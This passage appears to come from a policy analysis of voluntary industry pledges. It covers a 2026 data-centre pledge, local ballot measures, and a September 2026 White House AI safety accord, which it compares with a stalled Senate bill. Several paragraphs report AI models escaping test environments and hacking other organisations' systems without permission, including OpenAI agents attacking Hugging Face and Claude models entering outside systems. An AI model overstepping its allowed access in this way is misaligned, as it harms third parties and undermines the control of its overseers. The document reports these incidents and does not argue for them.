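The pledge probably gave Republicans a mild bill to support, but it may not explain why the bill was so mild. The bill would have amended a 1978 law. Under that law, state regulators must consider standards set by Congress but don't have to adopt them, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. Congress has also long left retail electricity rates to the states, and with an election five weeks away, neither party had much reason to give the other a victory.

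### Towns and counties vote

Local opposition was already strong when the companies signed. At least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Week's *The data center backlash*, and by the summer at least 67 towns had temporary bans. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that voters in Monterey Park, California, passed the country's first permanent citywide ban in June with 88 percent of the vote.

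CNBC counted 41 data centre ballot measures on 3 November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Twenty-one were in Ohio and seven in Illinois, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing over $450 million.

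*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) has a slightly different count of 42 questions, 32 binding and 10 advisory. The side favouring restrictions won all of them, with 60.1 to 88.3 percent of the vote and a median of 77.2 percent. Of the 38 places whose 2024 presidential vote the researchers could match, 29 had voted Republican, so the pledge Trump had promoted did not persuade many of his own supporters. But these places are not typical of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have organised to put it there.

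The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where Applied Digital was already building a data centre. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the proposal would not have affected the existing project, and that the mayor disputed that the result simply reflected residents' views on data centres.

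### Why the pledge did not end the opposition

Electricity was only one of the complaints. In a 2026 Pew survey cited in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), 38 percent of Americans said data centres raised home energy costs, but 39 percent said they harmed the environment and 30 percent said they made life worse for people nearby. The pledge did not cover water, noise or land. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign in Harwood, worried about noise near a primary school. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that residents there also resented learning of the project only about three weeks before construction, after two local mayors had signed confidentiality agreements.

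Ohio's experience suggests that even a binding promise on electricity would not have defused the pressure. AEP Ohio, one of the state's largest utilities, had a data centre tariff in place more than a year before the vote, yet over half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. But few voters follow utility rulings, and the tariff did not cover the whole state.

Local government also made opposition easier, so in the bargaining model companies have to concede more. A national ban would need a majority in Congress and probably the president's signature, but a few residents can petition for a town vote. People who would live beside a data centre also have much more at stake than the average electricity customer, so a promise worth a few dollars a month is unlikely to satisfy them.

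Bills kept rising as well. Utility Dive (2026) reports that wholesale power in PJM cost 46 percent more in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. The pledge could have done little about that, because PJM buys capacity well in advance and new power plants take years to build. But voters saw their costs rise after hearing that data centres would not increase them.

Respondents in these polls weren't asked whether they doubted the promise, so it is harder to tell how many did. Boak reports that Trump himself had said the companies needed "PR help", and that the March pledge did little to comfort voters. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 American adults, only 14 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. That shows pessimism about bills, but respondents may not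 have heard of the pledge.

### Would opposition have been greater without it?

The Annenberg survey found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. The companies signed the pledge partway through the interviews, which ran from 17 February to 20 March, so the survey can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. A 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, cited in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), had found 44 percent in support and 42 percent opposed. The questions may have differed, but opinion of data centres seems to have worsened before most people could have heard of the pledge. Opinion had not obviously recovered by October 2026, when 71 percent of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

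The pledge could have changed many people's minds without changing any result in the November votes. If it lowered support for restrictions by 10 points, about as much as a broad programme did among the public in Malhotra's experiment, median support would have been about 87 percent without it instead of 77. The industry would have lost either way, and even its closest defeat among the 42 questions was by 20 points.

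The AI Policy Institute's June poll on local bans suggests that a binding rule might have calmed more people. In March, Husted had praised the pledge as solving the problem, but in September he made a similar argument for a binding rule, telling the Senate that opposition would grow if senators failed to act. In November he lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers".

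There is little sign that the pledge slowed Congress. The House passed its bill within seven months of the signing, and the bill failed because most Senate Democrats thought it too weak. Heinrich's stronger version may have a better chance now that Democrats have won both chambers.

The local measures control where companies can build, not who pays for the power, so they do not replace such a law. A town in PJM that bans data centres can still face higher bills when a company builds one in the next county.

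## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have bound AI developers by law. The accord mostly expressed an existing refusal to regulate, rather than forestalling legislation. The White House released it hours after the senator objected, and talks on a stricter bill had already stalled. However, the Speaker of the House did offer the accord to reporters in place of a plan for legislation.

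### Overriding state laws first

For much of 2025 Republican leaders put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI than into writing federal rules. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him on a five-year ban with exemptions for subjects such as child safety, then backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

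The ban would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place, which helps explain the lopsided vote. Its supporters tried to attach federal preemption to the annual defence bill that December and failed again. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so he also asked his advisers to draft a bill.

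The White House (2026) followed in March with a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. The framework would have let states keep general laws that protect children, such as bans on sexual abuse material. The blogger thezvi, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, called this exemption "remarkably narrow". By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September.

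The dispute resembled the one over privacy. Most Republicans wanted a federal law mainly if it overrode state laws, and most Democrats would accept an override only in exchange for strong federal rules. This disagreement was more than a year old when the companies signed the accord.

### Voluntary testing and a bad summer

The administration became more interested in safety in 2026, but it chose voluntary arrangements each time. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under President Biden. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the administration's move as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

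On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that he had revoked Biden's mandatory reporting rule 17 months earlier. The new order restored some of the oversight but not the obligation to report. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order also aimed to reduce burdensome regulation of AI.

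Officials met the main companies on 4 August to settle how the review would work, then kept the resulting framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, was also unhappy, and objected in *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* that the White House had not explained what the testing was supposed to achieve.

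The need for reassurance was growing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also reached beyond a test environment. By 10 September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by mid-September executives were asking for rules, but Trump and Congress showed little urgency about writing them.

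### What the six companies signed

Trump hosted more than a dozen technology executives for lunch on 29 September. Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. The accord had fewer signatories than the 2023 White House commitments, but it included the American companies with the strongest models.

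webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the whole text, which fits on one page. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for all AI.) Each company commits to four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | How dangerous a model must be before the company stops |
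| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies, how often, and how much they can see |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What the committee must tell anyone else |

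The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text sets no deadline or penalty, gives no government body the right to review anything, and does not require anyone to publish an audit.

Outside audits are the accord's most substantial promise. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 a year before the accord. Five large developers have now accepted audits in principle, which could make it harder for them to argue that a legal requirement is unworkable. OpenAI's support for audits of children's chatbots had much the same effect in California.

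But the auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer plans to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and does so. An auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even if a sensible plan would cover one action in ten. Auditors would need an outside standard to call the plan itself inadequate, and the companies are to write the standards together.

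In the Swiss survey, external audits were among the features that made a voluntary programme credible enough to lower support for a law. People who hear that AI companies have agreed to independent audits may react the same way, and overvalue the pledge, if they don't know that the reports go to the company's own directors.

The promise that models will not hack other systems is easier to check, since victims usually find out eventually. It is also the only promise about a result the public can observe. Another attack would give legislators a plain example of failure, as the removal figures did in Germany. However, the accord does not require companies to disclose incidents, so the public would still depend on the victim or the company to reveal an attack.

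The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord also leaves out the hardest promise from Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy models with intolerable risks.

The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required it. Supporters of legislation can quote the first statement, and opponents can quote the second. But the first covers only "these steps", so a law on those terms would require the four layers of controls and audits without giving the federal government power to stop a release.

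Trump called the accord "morally binding". Companies that advertise their compliance but don't comply could still face consumer protection suits like those against OpenAI over ChatGPT. Investors in a listed company could also sue if its statements about audits were false.

### Four readings of one page

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated the accord as the end of the job. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". He told reporters that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

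Two weeks later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) was warmer about the accord, which had a published text, than he had been about the secret framework. He judged it a positive step in many ways, though one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which Tom Wheeler wrote for the Brookings Institution shortly before the signing, argued that self-regulation in general is not enough. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants to make sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

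Wheeler's concern gained support on the day of the signing, when, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's first two layers are internal monitoring and an internal team to check it. If the report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but no one who could make executives listen. An independent board committee might do that, depending on which directors sit on it.

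### The same day in the Senate

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate that day to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected.

The bill was too new to have a number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main terms, which show how far the accord fell short of a binding rule.

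| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The companies, at regular meetings | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Are the standards enforceable? | No | Yes |
| Access before release | None for the government | The board gets new models at least 45 days before release |
| Safety incidents | The company fixes problems internally | Report within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

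Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards also had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. He said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

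Roll Call's account does not list the companies' promise to regulate themselves among Cruz's reasons. He could not have cited the accord's text, because the White House released it later in the day. He must have known about the lunch, and he may have had reasons he did not state. But his stated objections match his record of pressing for federal preemption since at least the spring of 2025.

Cruz's behaviour the next day supports the same conclusion. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. The accord does not address deepfakes. Cruz had fallen out with Blackburn over AI regulation well before this, and he was evidently willing to stop AI bills from either party.

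The bill's supporters did discuss self-regulation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history could be trusted to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, mentioned the steps some companies had taken after the recent incidents but still wanted the bill, treating voluntary action as compatible with a law.

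Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the clearest use of the accord against legislation. Speaking to reporters after the lunch, he did not commit to any bill and instead described the coming accord as an industry "statement of principles" with "layers of internal and external review". He said that Congress would continue to deliberate. He also mentioned "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, but the text released that evening contains none.

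Johnson decides which bills reach the House floor, so his words matter more than most members'. His remarks fit Egorov and Harstad's model, in which an official who expects companies to act has a reason to wait. But they don't show that he would have brought a bill to the floor without the accord, and he had supported the 2025 attempt to override state laws.

Tillis, the only senator to vote for the 2025 ban, thought the meeting could start a process in which the industry would work out what "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, perhaps with certification, and legislators would then learn from the result. Senator Pryor used Merck's offer to Medicaid in much the same way, but he could already see Merck's terms and had a bill of his own.

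### A stricter draft had already stalled

Warner surely knew that his bill had little chance of passing by unanimous consent. Bipartisan talks in the Senate offered a more serious prospect of legislation. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called the bill under discussion the most likely vehicle for action that year, and reported on 11 September that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go.

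Three days later a draft became public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This went further than SB 53 and came closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Pressure also came from Congress. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. On the day of the accord, Hawley argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before release. He also planned a bill on AI companies' liability.

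By then the talks were in trouble. Hours before the lunch, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Companies and officials must have discussed the accord beforehand, so expectation of it could have weakened the talks in their last days. But the negotiators had been at odds since at least 10 September, over the same subjects that had divided Congress all along.

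The congressional calendar was also an obstacle. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Senators would have gone home that week even without an accord.

The draft's failure was a mixed result for people who want strict rules, because the draft would have overridden the state laws. Whether residents of California, New York and Illinois would have been safer under it depends on how a federal agency would have used its power to block models. Under an administration that did not want to "stifle" AI, the agency might never have used that power, while the states would have lost their power to require frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. The accord left those state laws in place.

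### What the companies want from the law

Some of the accord's signatories had been asking for a law, whereas in most accounts of forestalling, companies make concessions because they don't want one.

| Company | What it has asked for | Signed the accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal law making developers disclose their safety practices (2025) | Yes |
| OpenAI | A federal framework that codifies state laws (2026) | Yes |
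| Google | One national framework in place of state laws on frontier models (2025) | Yes |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most capable models (2023) | No |
| Meta | Lighter state regulation, with a political fund to elect candidates who support it (2025) | Yes |

These requests date from different years, and a company's lobbyists do not always ask for what its executives support in public. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban on state laws, although Microsoft had called for licences two years earlier.

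Anthropic has been the most consistent. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times that same month and called for a national transparency standard instead, and the company backed SB 53. By September 2026 he was also among the most outspoken supporters of slowing AI development. The accord is a weak substitute for what Anthropic wants, which may be why he described it coolly.

OpenAI changed its position most. In 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, the week of Trump's order on pre-release reviews, it published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws. OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and would soon have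 to comply with New York's, so a federal law copying them would require little more of it.

The important detail in any such proposal is whether states could still pass stricter rules. If federal law sets a minimum, California can add auditors or fines later, but a maximum freezes the rules at the level companies had accepted by 2026. Google's proposal would set a maximum for frontier models. So a company can sincerely ask for a binding rule while trying to prevent a stricter one.

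OpenAI and Anthropic had less reason than the tobacco companies to use a pledge to prevent any action by Congress. The White House had the clearest interest in a substitute for law, since it faced public alarm about AI but did not want to restrict it. President Clinton had also turned to voluntary programmes on climate, but only after trying to pass an energy tax.

Trump also gave up his bargaining power before the meeting with the executives began. He had threatened the drug companies with price controls and tariffs and set them a deadline. But on the morning of 29 September he promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support "guardrails". Asked later why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." In Glachant's model, companies' promises depend on the threat of a law, and Trump had told the AI companies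 not to expect one from him.

### From October to December

Trump said at the signing that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would monitor it. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. The task force can ask companies about their audits, but the accord doesn't require them to answer.

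He wavered on regulation. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He might therefore sign a mild law, but companies have little reason to expect him to sign a strict one.

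The public was already growing more sceptical of AI when the companies signed, according to Roll Call. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by such a wide margin that even a very effective pledge would probably have left most of them wanting a government requirement.

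Activists kept campaigning after the accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, covered it alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A promise of better internal controls offers such a group almost nothing, because Team Human objects to the pace of development. The activists in Malhotra's experiments, by contrast, had read about industries offering part of what they wanted.

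The election changed the outlook more than the accord did. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won Congress and will choose the committee chairs from January 2027. Cruz will then lose control of the Commerce Committee's agenda, though he will still be able to object on the floor.

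Federal preemption without strong federal rules is now very unlikely, because it would need many Democratic votes. A strict federal law is also unlikely. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to end debate, and Hawley might be one. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The most likely federal law is therefore a compromise that Trump would sign, and negotiators could well start from the four layers that the companies have already accepted. Meanwhile, state legislatures can keep going further.

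### Cause or symptom?

Congress had passed no federal AI law by early December, but the accord could have caused that inaction only if Congress had been about to act. Congress had no agreed bipartisan bill, its members were leaving to campaign, and the main Republican negotiator in the Senate wanted any deal to override state laws. If the chance of a federal AI law by the end of 2026 was, say, one in twenty before the signing, the accord can't have reduced it by more than five percentage points.

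Trump's refusal to regulate AI also long predated the accord. He revoked Biden's reporting rule on his first day in office, backed the ban on state laws, and chose voluntary testing in May, June and August 2026. The accord continued this approach and looks like a result of weak federal pressure, even though public pressure was strong.

The accord may still have eased pressure for binding rules. Johnson offered it in place of a legislative plan, and Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had taken responsibility. An undecided Republican could now tell worried constituents that something had been done, which would have been harder in August, when the only federal framework was secret. But no one is on record as having withdrawn a bill or changed a vote because of the accord, and Warner, Schatz and Hawley kept pressing for binding rules after the companies had agreed to sign or while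 they were signing.

The accord may have been aimed more at the next Congress than at this one. Executives who expected Democrats to win had a reason to show early that audits and board oversight were already under way. A Democratic bill in 2027 would be a fairer test of whether the accord reduces pressure for binding rules than the events of 29 September. Republican senators who oppose the bill may say that the companies are already doing what is needed. Its sponsors could then ask to see the audits, which the six companies never promised to publish.
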